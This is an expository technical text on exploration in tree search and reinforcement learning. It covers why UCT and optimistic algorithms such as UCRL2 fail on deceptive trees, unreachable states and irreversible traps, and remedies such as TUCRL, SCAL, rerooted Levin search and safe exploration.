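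A single misleading reward can also make the search take very long. In *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024) describe a binary tree with a modest reward directly below the root on one side and a reward of 1 deep on the other. If the modest reward is 0.5 and the large one is at depth 20, the AlphaZero rule with a uniform prior and c = 2 needs at least (0.5 × 2¹⁹)² simulations, or about 69 billion, to find the large reward, while breadth-first search needs at most 2.1 million.

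### Why did it work in Go?

The D-chain is a worst case in which all early evidence points the wrong way. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on random game trees, where moves have random values and the sum decides who wins. The number of simulations UCT needed grew roughly with the square root of the number of final positions. This matches alpha-beta search, the standard method for two-player games, which skips branches that cannot affect the result. (In these tests they used a bonus that they had adjusted to the depth of the node.)

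The first program to play Go at master level on the small 9×9 board used UCT. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, note that the very large number of moves per position and the lack of a good formula for evaluating positions had held back conventional search in Go. UCT can search a few promising lines deeply, and even random play to the end of the game gives some indication of who is ahead.

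Attempts to repeat this success in chess failed. Ramanujan and colleagues first compared UCT with conventional search when neither had any chess knowledge and both examined about the same number of positions. UCT scored 74% against a conventional search two moves deep and 96% against one six moves deep, counting a draw as half a win. But when both methods could use the evaluation formula from the program GNU Chess, UCT with 50,000 simulations was only about as strong as the two-move search.

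They attribute the difference to the structure of the game. In chess, a wrong move often gives the opponent one reply that starts a short forced sequence and wins material or the game, while most other replies are harmless. Averaging over many replies hides the dangerous one. Ramanujan and colleagues found that 26 of 50 complete grandmaster games contained at least one position where searches two and eight moves deep disagreed significantly about the value of the best move.

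Averaging also makes recovery slow. If a node has an average of v after n visits, and the search then finds a winning line there worth 1 every time, the number of further visits needed to raise the average to a target τ is

n × (τ − v) / (1 − τ)

A move that averages 0.2 after 1,000 visits needs another 1,667 visits, all of them wins, to reach an average of 0.7. In artificial games with a short winning line on one side and a deeply hidden loss on the other, UCT settled on the win after about 560 simulations when its first samples happened to favour the correct side, and after about 3,800 when they favoured the losing side.

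Tree search later overcame its failure in chess when AlphaZero mastered the game using the PUCT rule and a neural network trained on games against itself. The network supplies both the prior and an estimate of each position's value, so the search no longer depends on random play. This success is evidence that good guidance can make up for the weak guarantee, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes a search without such guidance.

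### Where programs use these rules now

AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in the proof-checking language Lean, descends from AlphaZero. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) lists it among the systems that select nodes by PUCT. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that in its main training, AlphaProof starts with 250 simulations per attempt at a problem and multiplies this by 1.17 after each failure, up to 16,000. Under the plain AlphaZero rule with a uniform prior, reaching the end of a 14-step D-chain would exceed that limit even if the number of simulations needed only doubled with each step, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384. With budgets of this size, the quality of the network's suggestions matters more than how the bonus behaves as the number of simulations grows without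 bound.

Tree search is no longer the main approach to such proofs. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes the leading provers as agents that write whole proofs and revise them using feedback from Lean.

The rules have spread to other kinds of search. The program in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) uses PUCT to choose which piece of code to improve next. *ScreenSearch* (2026) uses it to explore the menus and windows of computer programs. With the same suggested actions, PUCT found about 1.6 new states on average, compared with 0.1 for a search that always took the most promising action. In a test on the text editor Notepad, replacing a uniform prior with a learned one raised the number of newly reached states from 10 to about 14. So the bonus and the prior both helped. But the advantage depends on the task. *Automated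 Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) compares several search methods, including PUCT, and finds that none is best for every task.

In simulation, only the final recommendation matters. Bubeck and colleagues proved for bandits that low regret during the trials can make that recommendation worse. Domshlak and Feldman argue in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that UCT is unlikely to be the best form of Monte Carlo search for choosing an agent's next action.

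### What would fix it?

One option is to enlarge the bonus until adding it to the estimated value gives a true upper bound. Nodes with more of the tree below them need a larger increase, because errors build up from level to level. Coquelin and Munos multiply the bonus by a factor that grows like (1 + √2)^(D−d) for a node at depth d in a tree of depth D. They prove that regret after n simulations is then at most of order (1 + √2)^D × √n, up to logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with n. The bound is therefore exponential in depth rather than doubly exponential. But in a tree of depth 20, the bonus for the two moves at the root is about 32 million times its usual width. If one move always leads to 0 and the other always to 1, the search still tries both about equally often for a time exponential in D, whereas ordinary UCT would favor the better move almost at once.

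Another algorithm, Flat-UCB, treats every final position as an option in one large bandit problem. Its bounds are sound because each final position has a fixed reward distribution. But it has to try every final position, and a binary tree of depth 20 has more than a million.

BAST, a third proposal from Coquelin and Munos, assumes that final positions in the same good branch have similar values. If the values below an optimal node at depth d differ from the best by at most δ(d), an upper bound for that node is its average plus δ(d) plus an ordinary confidence bonus. The search uses the lower of this bound and the highest bound among the node's children. The method is essentially UCT when δ = 0 and is Flat-UCB when δ is infinite.

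Coquelin and Munos compared UCT, Flat-UCB and BAST on finding the highest point of a function with a broad hump and a much narrower, higher peak. After 10 million noisy trials, UCT was still stuck on the hump. BAST did better than both of the others with a suitable δ, but the user has to supply δ. If it is too small, the bound can again be too low, and if it is too large, the search excludes very little. Smoothness doesn't help on the D-chain. Every node on the way to the end has an exit worth 0 somewhere below it, so the only valid δ is 1, which rules nothing out.

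Other methods change how the search combines results. Power-UCT, analysed in *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), replaces the average with a power mean, which gives more weight to high results. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) scores a starting point by the best result reached from it. These changes speed up recovery once the search has found a good result. But they would not help the search reach the end of the D-chain sooner, because until it gets there, every reward it finds past an exit is lower than the reward for taking that exit.

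Instead of averages, Levin tree search uses a policy that assigns probabilities to the actions. It visits nodes in increasing order of their depth divided by the probability of reaching them under that policy. If the policy reaches a solution at depth d with probability π, the search is guaranteed to reach it within 1 + d/π visits. For a solution that takes 20 correct actions, this is at most 165 visits if the policy gives each action a probability of 0.9, but about 21 million if it gives each a probability of 0.5. Misleading rewards can't slow the search down, but it can't benefit from helpful rewards either.

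Orseau and colleagues add rerooting, which in effect starts a new Levin search at every node visited. It divides effort among these searches according to weights, which can come from rewards or other signs of progress. With the rewards as weights and a uniform policy, their algorithm needs at most (D + 1) × 2^D visits on the D-chain. For D = 33, this bound is about 290 billion, 34 times the figure for breadth-first search.

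The benefit is much larger when some of the signs are correct. Suppose a solution lies at depth 100 of a binary tree, and 1,000 nodes at depth 50 carry a marker, one of which is on the path to the solution. Levin search needs at least 2⁹⁹ (about 6 × 10²⁹) visits without rerooting and about 2 × 10¹⁸ with it.

Each misleading marker takes a share of the search effort, so with unlimited misleading markers of equal weight, the search may never find the solution. Orseau and colleagues prevent this by dividing each new weight by the total so far, which keeps the number of visits within a logarithmic factor of the bound for Levin search alone. They prove these bounds but leave learned weights and practical applications to later work. Their algorithm also works only on deterministic problems, whereas UCT can handle chance events and opponents.

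## What happens when the hoped-for states cannot be reached?

On the D-chain, the search misses a large reward that it could reach. *Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty Should be Refutable* (Ortner, 2008) describes the opposite failure, in which an agent pursues a reward that it can never reach. The environment has two states. The agent starts in the first, where it has two actions that both always leave it there. It doesn't know this, but it knows that a second state exists. Because it has never been to the second state, it assumes that it could stay there and collect the highest possible reward forever.

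Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, action A gives a reward of 0.8 and action B gives 0.4. For simplicity, suppose also that the agent knows A never leads to the second state. If B has failed to reach that state in n tries, the statistical "rule of three" puts the highest plausible transition probability p at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 failures, the agent can still believe that B will succeed within about 333 more tries on average, and after a million failures, within about 333,000.

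If the agent maximises its long-run average reward, the length of this wait does not matter, because a finite wait does not affect an average over infinite time. Under the most favourable plausible model, B always has an average reward of 1, compared with 0.8 for A. The agent therefore takes B forever and loses 0.4 per step.

If A might lead to the second state too, the agent loses less but still can't stop losing. It now expects an average reward of 1 in the long run from either action, so it chooses the one with the smaller expected shortfall during the wait. While waiting, it earns 0.2 less than 1 per step with A and 0.6 less with B. If the plausible probability for each action is 3/n, the expected total shortfalls stay equal when the agent takes A three times as often as B. It then spends a quarter of its time on B and loses 0.1 per step on average. With wider confidence bounds that shrink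 like 1/√n, it spends a tenth of its time on B and loses 0.04 per step. In every case, regret grows linearly with time.

### Optimism that no evidence can refute

The usual argument for optimism relies on disappointing rewards being evidence against the optimistic model. Here the model predicts a long run of disappointing rewards before the transition, so they are only weak evidence against it. By the measure of evidence from the bandit section, one failed try gives about p units against the hypothesis that the transition has a small probability p. Enough failures will rule out any particular p, but smaller values always remain possible. Ortner calls the claim that an outcome has positive probability an existence claim over infinitely many trials, which no finite run of failures can refute.

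Ortner connects this with the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a hypothesis is empirical only if observations could refute it, and that science progresses by testing such hypotheses. In his view, refutable optimism works because the agent does rather well as long as its hypothesis survives. If the hypothesis is statistical, the agent has to choose how improbable the observations must be under it before rejecting it. Transition probabilities can be arbitrarily small, so no single threshold is right for every MDP, and "giving up optimism may always happen one step too early".

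Ortner suggests in a footnote that the same criticism applies to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should live as a believer because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite cost. The wager assumes a positive probability of getting to heaven, and nobody can refute that assumption by observation. He is unsure whether an MDP is a fair model of the wager. He also draws a comparison with chess programs that count material. If a chain of pawns blocks the whole board, such a program may rate the position as winning for White because White has more pieces, even though White can never use them.

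An agent that treats unseen transitions as impossible makes the opposite mistake. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) describes a state with a very rare exit to the rest of the environment. With two actions, 1,000 samples of each and an exit probability of 1 in 4,000, there is about a 61% chance that the data contain no exit. The estimated long-run reward from that state is then the reward for staying there, which can be far from the true value.

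### How discounting ends the chase

Ortner notes that most optimistic algorithms avoid the problem by discounting future rewards, so that a long wait does reduce the value of what comes after it. Take γ = 0.9. Action A, at 0.8 per step, is worth 8 in total, and the second state, at 1 per step, is worth 10. One try of B followed by a return to A if it fails is worth

0.4 + 0.9 × [10p + 8(1 − p)] = 7.6 + 1.8p

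This exceeds 8 only if p is above 0.4/1.8, or about 0.22. By the rule of three, the highest plausible p drops below that level after 14 failed tries. The agent then returns to A, having lost 0.4 on each try.

The agent never shows that the transition is impossible. It only shows that the transition is too unlikely to be worth the wait, and the number of tries this takes depends on the discount factor:

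| Discount factor | Probability needed | Failed tries before the agent stops | Reward lost, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 14 | 5.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 149 | 60 |
| 0.999 | 0.0020 | 1,499 | 600 |

As γ approaches 1, the number of tries before the agent stops grows without limit, which brings back the problem of endless trying. The agent may also stop too soon. If the true probability of success is 0.25, B is worth trying, but there is a 1.8% chance that the first 14 tries all fail and the agent stops.

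Discounting also makes guarantees easier to prove. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, compare each reward with what an optimal discounted policy could earn from the agent's current state. Even without any assumption about which states the agent can reach, regret measured this way can grow more slowly than time.

R-MAX avoids this problem differently. It requires a rough estimate of how long an optimal policy takes to get close to its long-run average reward, which limits how rare a useful transition can be. Ignoring every state the agent hasn't visited does not always solve the problem, as Ortner's second example shows. The agent starts in the second state, where both actions take it permanently to the first. It has tried only one of them, so it can still assume that the other would have let it stay and collect the highest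 reward. It then spends the rest of its time trying to get back to the second state.

### Unreachable states in ordinary tasks

Programmers often create unreachable states by accident. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) gives two examples from standard test problems. In Mountain Car, a weak car in a valley has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The usual description allows every combination of a position from −1.2 to 0.6 and a velocity from −0.07 to 0.07. But the car can't be moving right at −1.2, the left edge, because it would have to have gained that speed from even further left. In the Atari game Breakout, the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. A wall with a hole in its middle is a valid picture, but the player can't produce it from a solid wall.

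UCRL2 is optimistic about every state it has never visited, so it keeps trying to reach the unreachable ones, and its regret grows linearly. To remove those states by hand, the programmer must know in advance which states the agent can reach, and working that out is often tedious and sometimes impossible. Tasks that reset after a fixed number of steps don't have this problem.

### TUCRL: when to stop believing in a transition

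Fruit and colleagues propose an algorithm called TUCRL (truncated upper-confidence reinforcement learning) that needs no prior knowledge of this kind. It can't simply run UCRL2 on the states it has visited, since it might then never discover useful ones nearby. Instead it keeps a list of states it has never visited, and at step t it treats a transition from a state-action pair to any of them as impossible if

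n − 1 > √(t/(SA))

where n is the number of times it has tried the pair, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The limit rises with t, so TUCRL later reconsiders transitions that it had ruled out.

In Ortner's first example, S and A are both 2. The limit is about 50 tries at step 10,000 and 500 at step 1,000,000. When the agent has tried B fewer times than the limit, it takes B until it has doubled its number of tries, then doesn't take B again until t has roughly quadrupled. Over a million steps it tries B between 500 and 1,000 times and loses 200 to 400, while an agent that spends a quarter of its time on B loses 100,000.

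Cutting transitions complicates the regret proof because the true environment may no longer be among the plausible models. Fruit and colleagues prove that, after an initial phase, the planner's prediction is still at least as high as the true optimum. If every unvisited state is unreachable, TUCRL has cut only transitions that don't exist. If an unvisited state is reachable, the agent hasn't tried some state-action pair often enough for TUCRL to cut its transitions to unvisited states. In the planner's model, the agent can then reach an unvisited state and collect the highest reward forever, and no true average reward can exceed that. The agent spends only about 2√(SAT) of its T steps on such pairs, so this optimism adds only limited regret.

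Leaving out constants and logarithms, the resulting regret bound for rewards between 0 and 1 is

D√(ΓSAT) + D²S³A

Here Γ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. In the first term, D, Γ and S refer only to the part of the environment that the agent can reach, so unreachable states no longer make the bound infinite. The S in the second term still counts every state in the description. With 500 states and 6 actions, S³A alone is 750 million. Since regret can't exceed T, the bound is uninformative for runs shorter than 750 million steps.

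The experiments suggest that the method is useful much sooner. Fruit and colleagues tested it on the taxi problem, in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination on a small grid. The problem's standard description has 500 states, 100 of them unreachable. In 20 runs, UCRL2's regret grew linearly while TUCRL learned the task. With the unreachable states removed, TUCRL did only slightly worse than UCRL2. But Fruit and colleagues had shrunk the confidence intervals to a hundredth of their theoretical width, so the regret bound doesn't cover the algorithms they ran.

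Another test of TUCRL used an environment with three states, one of them unreachable. Regret rose in increasingly infrequent jumps, as the agent occasionally returned to transitions it had ruled out. Overall, regret grew like √T.

### Why logarithmic regret has to wait

UCRL2's regret eventually grows only logarithmically when every state is reachable. Fruit and colleagues prove that when some states may be unreachable, no agent can achieve logarithmic regret in general unless its regret grows linearly for an exponentially long time in other environments. In their example, the agent starts in state x. Action d keeps it there and gives a reward of 1/2. Action b gives no reward but with probability ε moves the agent to state y, where it can collect a reward of 1 at every step. If ε is 0, the agent should always take d, and otherwise it should take b until it reaches y.

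Until the agent reaches y, it sees the same thing whatever ε is, so it must behave the same way. Suppose that when ε is 0, it tries b N times in T steps, for a regret of N/2. If ε is instead 1/N, and N is at least 10, the same agent has more than a one-in-three chance of never reaching y in those T steps. If it never reaches y, it loses at least 1/2 per step, so its expected regret is at least T/6.

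An agent whose regret is ln T when ε is 0 can make only 2 ln T tries, so it doesn't reach 100 tries until step e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. If ε is actually 0.01, it has a 37% chance of still being in x after those 100 tries. An agent that makes √(T/4) tries, like TUCRL, reaches 100 by step 40,000. Fruit and colleagues conclude that an efficient agent should accept regret of order √T. This seems right, since few applications could wait e⁵⁰ steps for the logarithmic rate to become an advantage.

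### Limiting how much better another state can be

An agent can also stop trying to reach a hoped-for state if it knows a limit on W, the span of the bias. Suppose it knows that W is at most 10, so no state can be worth over 10 units more than another. If B leads with probability p to a state that gives reward r per step forever, the agent waits 1/p steps on average and gets r − 0.4 less reward at each of them than it would in that state. The two states therefore differ in value by (r − 0.4)/p, which is at most 10 only if r is at most 0.4 + 10p. Once p is below 0.04, the hoped-for state can't give more reward per step than the 0.8 from A. By the rule of three, the agent can put p below 0.04 after 75 failed tries, so it stops then.

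One version of *REGAL* subtracts a penalty proportional to the span from each model's predicted reward, but the right penalty depends on how often the agent will visit each state-action pair in the coming episode, which it can't know in advance. Another version discards models whose span exceeds a given limit, c. *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* (Fruit, Pirotta and colleagues, 2018) made this second approach practical with an algorithm called SCAL. At each step of its planning calculation, SCAL caps every state's value at c above the lowest value. If c is at least W and at least 1, its regret is of order c√(ΓSAT), even when the diameter is infinite.

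The SCAL paper reports tests on the three-state environment mentioned above. When the rare transition had a probability of 0.005, the diameter was about 200 but the span only about 1, and SCAL did better than UCRL2. When the probability was 0, UCRL2's regret grew linearly, while SCAL quickly found the best policy. SCAL also beat TUCRL on the taxi problem. But SCAL has to be given c, and a value that is too low can make it settle for a much worse policy. In the example with a limit of 10, if B does lead to a reward of 1 with probability 0.02, the true span is 30. Unless the agent reaches that reward in its first 75 tries, it settles for a reward of 0.8.

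Estimating the span accurately from data can take arbitrarily many samples. Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann (2024), in *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge*, describe an environment where two policies are almost equally good. The span is 0.5 if one is slightly better, but can be 50 or more if the other is. The agent has to find out which is better before it can give a tight bound on the span, and this takes more samples the closer the two policies are.

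The third version of *REGAL* was supposed to work without a known limit. It guesses the length of each episode, sets the penalty accordingly, and doubles the guess if the episode runs longer. In an appendix to the TUCRL paper, Fruit and colleagues report a mistake in the regret proof for this version of *REGAL*. For an episode of actual length v and guessed length g, the proof needs √v − v/√g to be at most 0. It replaces v with g in both terms, which gives 0. But v can be smaller than g, and the replacement makes the subtracted term too large in that case. With a guess of 64 and an actual length of 16, the expression is 4 − 2 = 2. They couldn't repair the proof, and suspected that the penalty might not work at all when the diameter is infinite.

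Other methods have since succeeded without a known span. PMEVI-DT, from Boone and Zhang, limits the span to T^(1/5), which exceeds any fixed W once T is large enough. FOCUS, from Zamir and colleagues, uses √(T/(S³A)) as the limit and reaches the best possible rate after about W²S³A steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. For the 20-cell corridor this is about 14,000 steps, far fewer than PMEVI-DT needs. Zamir and colleagues also prove that the part of the regret bound that matters in short runs must grow at least like W² when the span is unknown, whereas W is enough when it is known.

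In some tasks, the rewards limit the span. Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. They give it a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and return it to the start after each success. The agent can then hope to find only a shortcut to the goal in an unvisited state, not a new reward. They prove that UCRL2's regret stays of order √T even if some states are unreachable from others, as long as the agent can reach the goal from every state.

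### What if the agent can't get back to where it started?

TUCRL's guarantee assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. Tasks with regular resets satisfy this, including the usual versions of Mountain Car, the taxi problem and Atari games. Ortner's second example does not, because the agent leaves its starting state on the first step and can never return. TUCRL's rule wouldn't help there, since it cuts only transitions to states the agent has never visited. The methods that limit the span cover this example, because the best long-run average is the same from both states. Fruit and colleagues left open how to extend TUCRL to such starting states.

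The assumption holds if the robot mower starts at the bottom of the steep ditch. It can't leave the ditch, so it can always return to where it started, and TUCRL makes it spend less and less of its time trying to reach the lawn. The assumption fails if the mower starts on the lawn, because it can drive into the ditch and never get back.

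## How does optimism lead an agent into a state with no reward left?

An optimistic mower may drive into the ditch because the grass at the bottom, which it has never seen, could be the best in the garden. The same mistake can occur in a simpler problem, where an agent chooses between a safe action and an untried door. The safe action gives a reward of 0.5 each time the agent takes it. The door leads to a room the agent can never leave, where every step gives a reward of 1 if the door is good and 0 if it is bad.

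With a discount factor of 0.9, the safe action is worth 5, a good door 10 and a bad door 0. The optimist compares 10 with 5 and enters. The probability that the door is good matters only if it is low enough for the agent to rule that possibility out, which it can't do without data about the door. If only one such door in a hundred is good, entering is worth 0.1 on average, a fiftieth of the safe action's value, but the optimist still enters, as would Brafman and Tennenholtz's R-MAX.

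The optimist takes the risk even when the possible gain is tiny. If the good room gave a reward of 0.51 per step, the optimist would compare 5.1 with 5 and risk losing 5 to gain 0.1. Discounting stops an agent from waiting forever for an unreachable state, but it doesn't help here. With its original reward, the good room is worth twice as much as the safe action at every discount factor, because its rewards start immediately. Even if it gave no reward for the first six steps, it would be worth 10 × 0.9⁶, or about 5.3, which is still more than 5.

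If the door is bad, the agent receives 0 where its model predicted 1. This single step refutes the model, whereas a million failures couldn't in Ortner's example. But the agent can't use the correction, because no action in the bad room gives any reward. R-MAX would remain optimistic even there and would try each action in case it gave a reward.

### Heaven and hell

In 2000, Marcus Hutter described a starker choice in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The agent's first action, 0 or 1, decides all its future rewards. In one world, action 1 leads to "heaven" and action 0 leads to "hell", where the rewards at every step are 1 and 0 respectively. In the other world, action 0 leads to heaven and action 1 leads to hell. Whichever action the agent picks, it collects a total reward of T over T steps in one world and nothing in the other.

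*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls a class of problems learnable if some algorithm guarantees regret that grows more slowly than time. The heaven and hell example shows that reinforcement learning is not learnable without restrictions on the environment. Choosing by coin flip doesn't help, since the expected regret after T steps is then T/2 in both worlds.

Hutter suggested it would be fairer to count the wrong choice as one error than as the loss of T rewards, because the agent had too little information to choose correctly. Later theorems that count a trapped agent as optimal use the same idea. This is a reasonable way to judge the agent's decision, but the agent still loses all the rewards its designer wanted it to earn.

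Every agent has to guess in the heaven and hell example, so it is not an argument against optimism in particular. But in the door example, the agent can keep earning 0.5 without guessing.

### Can any rule avoid the loss?

Suppose an agent takes the safe action k times and then enters the door, in a run of T steps. If the door is good, it loses 0.5 on each of the k steps it waited, compared with entering at once. If the door is bad, it loses 0.5 on each of the remaining T − k steps. So

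regret if the door is good + regret if the door is bad = 0.5k + 0.5(T − k) = 0.5T

This holds for every k, including k = T, when the agent never enters. If the agent chooses k at random, each value of k has the same probability whether the door is good or bad, because the agent sees the same rewards before entering in both cases. The two expected regrets therefore still add up to 0.5T, so at least one of them is 0.25T or more.

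| Rule, over 1,000 steps | Regret if the door is good | Regret if the door is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Enter at once | 0 | 500 |
| Never enter | 500 | 0 |
| Take the safe action 400 times, then enter | 200 | 300 |
| Flip a coin: enter at once or never | 250 | 250 |

TUCRL could limit its losses because it lost only a little reward each time it failed to reach a new state, but an agent that tries the bad door once loses all future reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the dilemma in general terms. An untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk trying it. The proof above assumes that the agent can learn nothing about the door from outside, so it would fail if the door had a window or the agent had an adviser who had seen the room.

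Every rule faces this difficulty, but the optimist always enters at once. Its worst-case regret is 0.5T, the same as for an agent that never enters and twice that of the coin-flipper. If only one door in a hundred is good, the optimist's average regret over 1,000 steps is 495, while that of an agent that never enters is 5. A Bayesian agent would take these odds into account, and a pessimistic one would consider only the bad room.

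Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, observe that optimistic agents investigate whether a policy is as good as it might be, but not whether it is very bad. They argue that an agent can rationally prefer an option worth between 0.2 and 0.85 to one worth between 0.7 and 0.8. If all values in each range are equally likely, the first option averages only 0.525 and the second 0.75. They reason that the agent faces a long sequence of choices in an unknown environment, so what it learns now can improve later choices. This is a good reason to try an uncertain restaurant, but it doesn't apply to the bad door, because no choice made after going through it can make a difference.

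### A danger spread over many uses

An action can also be safe on most occasions and still ruin the agent in the end. Suppose a risky action pays 1 each time but has a probability of 0.01 of ending all future reward. The safe action again pays 0.5. Let γ be 0.999, so that the agent cares about the distant future. The true values are

always safe: 0.5/(1 − 0.999) = 500

always risky: 1/(1 − 0.999 × 0.99) ≈ 91

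If an optimistic agent considers a risk of zero plausible, it values the risky action at 1,000 and takes it. On average, the accident comes on the 100th use. The table shows what the agent can infer, at the 95% level, if it has had no accident so far.

| Uses without an accident | Share of agents that get this far | Highest plausible risk | Lowest plausible risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 26% | 0 |
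| 100 | 37% | 3% | 0 |
| 300 | 5% | 1% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.3% | 0 |

Each time the agent uses the action without an accident, the highest plausible risk falls. But an optimistic agent acts on the lowest plausible risk, which stays at zero until an accident happens. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, an optimistic agent needs strong negative evidence before it gives up an action. Here the only such evidence is the accident itself, after which no action gives any reward.

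The agent couldn't safely test the action for longer, either. Always taking the risky action is better than always playing safe only if the risk of an accident is below about 0.1% per use. To establish this with 95% confidence, the agent would need to take the action about 3,000 times without an accident. With a true risk of 1%, about one agent in 12 trillion would survive that long. Even if the risk were exactly 0.1%, only 5% of agents would survive the test.

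An agent that estimates risk from the observed frequency of accidents makes the same mistake as an optimistic one, because its estimate stays at zero until the first accident, however many uses come before it. Until then, optimism is no worse than relying on the observed frequency.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that tries many different things once each. If each of 300 untried doors has a 1% chance of being a trap and is otherwise harmless but no better than the safe action, an optimistic agent that tries them all has a 5% chance of surviving.

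### How many tasks are reversible?

The usual defence of optimism is that these examples violate the assumptions behind its guarantees. UCRL2's guarantee assumes a finite diameter. Jaksch and colleagues point out that the best long-run average reward is then the same from every starting state, and they measure regret against that average. With a bad door, the best average is 0.5 outside the room and 0 inside it, so there is no single average to measure regret against.

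An agent can get a good result without full reversibility. According to *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026), it can be enough for every state to be escapable, meaning that the agent can get from it to the states that an optimal policy keeps visiting. The mower's one-way delivery ramp meets this condition, but the bad room doesn't.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* defines a recoverable environment by comparing two agents. One follows the best policy from the start, and the other behaves as badly as possible until time t and then switches to the best policy. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected future values shrinks to zero as t grows. If the environment is recoverable and the discounting is suitable, an agent whose expected value converges to the optimum has regret that grows more slowly than time.

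This condition is stricter than being able to return. With γ fixed at 0.9, an agent ten unrewarded steps away from a state that gives a reward of 1 per step has only 35% of the value of an agent already there, no matter how late in the run it is. This loss becomes small only if the agent looks further ahead as time passes.

A way back may also be too slow to be useful. Suppose the bad room has an exit that works once in a million attempts. The diameter is now finite, so UCRL2's guarantee applies, but an optimistic agent that enters the room loses 500,000 units of reward on average before it gets out. In a run of 100,000 steps, it has only about a 10% chance of getting out, so the room is almost as bad as a permanent trap.

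The assumption is often false for physical machines. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) note that researchers present reversibility as a harmless technical condition, although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. A helicopter that crashes while learning to fly can't recover on its own. There is nearly always a small chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the system, as in the example with the 1% risk.

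Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only up to 5 degrees. When it followed its exploration bonuses without a safety limit, it soon got stuck in a crater, having reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, by 3,214 units. When the researchers restricted it to plans that preserved a 98% chance of returning to its starting point, the reduction was 7,680 units. With a 70% chance, it was 35,975. These figures come from one area, but the safety limit also increased the share of squares explored in randomly generated grid worlds.

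Some false assumptions do more harm than others. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, compare reversibility with the common assumption that measurement errors follow a bell curve. Algorithms that assume a bell curve often do only slightly worse when the errors have another shape. An algorithm that assumes reversibility, however, has no reason to avoid traps and may fail catastrophically when it meets one.

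### Practising in simulation

A planner with an exact simulator can discover in simulation that the door is bad, then take the safe action in the real world. But the simulator must model the room accurately, so its designer must know what is behind the door or have data from agents that have entered.

Even with such data, a learned simulator's predictions can leave out the danger. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can reach its goal in 10 steps across ice or in 20 steps by a detour. Halfway across the ice, it has a 50% chance of falling through and losing the rest of a 50-step episode. If a failure counts as 50 steps, the direct route takes 30 on average, so the detour is better. But a simulator trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes,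 which lies between crossing and falling. A planner that uses only this prediction doesn't account for the fall and chooses the ice.

In a simulated navigation task of this kind, a planner that used one predicted future per plan reached the goal in 77.5% of 200 episodes, while every planner that sampled several futures reached it in at least 96.5%. When Chowdhury and colleagues switched off the hazard, the task was easy, and one predicted future per plan was enough in at least 99.5% of episodes. With the hazard on, letting the single-future planner examine at least 20 times as many plans improved its success rate by only 10 percentage points, and doing the same on three other tasks improved it by almost nothing.

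These planners weren't exploring optimistically, so the experiment tests only how well a simulation reveals traps. Sampling several futures worked because the training data included episodes in which agents had fallen. An optimistic agent considering an action that nobody has tried has no such data. Plaut and colleagues argue that even if agents train in a laboratory where every error is recoverable, sufficiently general ones will inevitably meet new situations once they are in use, and that models often behave unpredictably in such situations.

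### Starting again after a mistake

Resets are the strongest defence. Suppose the door example restarts every 100 steps with the same door, and the agent remembers what happened. If the door is bad, the optimist loses 50 in the first episode and nothing after that. If the door is good, it gains 50 per episode over an agent that never enters.

*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. In its setting, some actions are invalid, and taking one sends the agent to a "cemetery" state, where it gets no reward for the rest of the episode. Each attempt reveals an exact score that shows whether the action was valid. The scores depend on d unknown weights, and the agent already knows the rest of the environment. When an optimistic agent is unsure whether an action is valid, it assumes that it is if this would allow more reward.

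Whenever the optimist does worse than the best policy in an episode, it learns something new about the weights. With d weights, this can happen at most d times. The optimist loses at most H each time, since H is the highest possible reward in an episode of H steps. Total regret is therefore at most dH, however many episodes there are. With ten weights and 100 steps, that is 1,000. Reboul and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee an expected regret below H(d − 1)/4, or 225 here, once there are enough episodes. They note that the cemetery state makes it necessary to study the problem in episodes.

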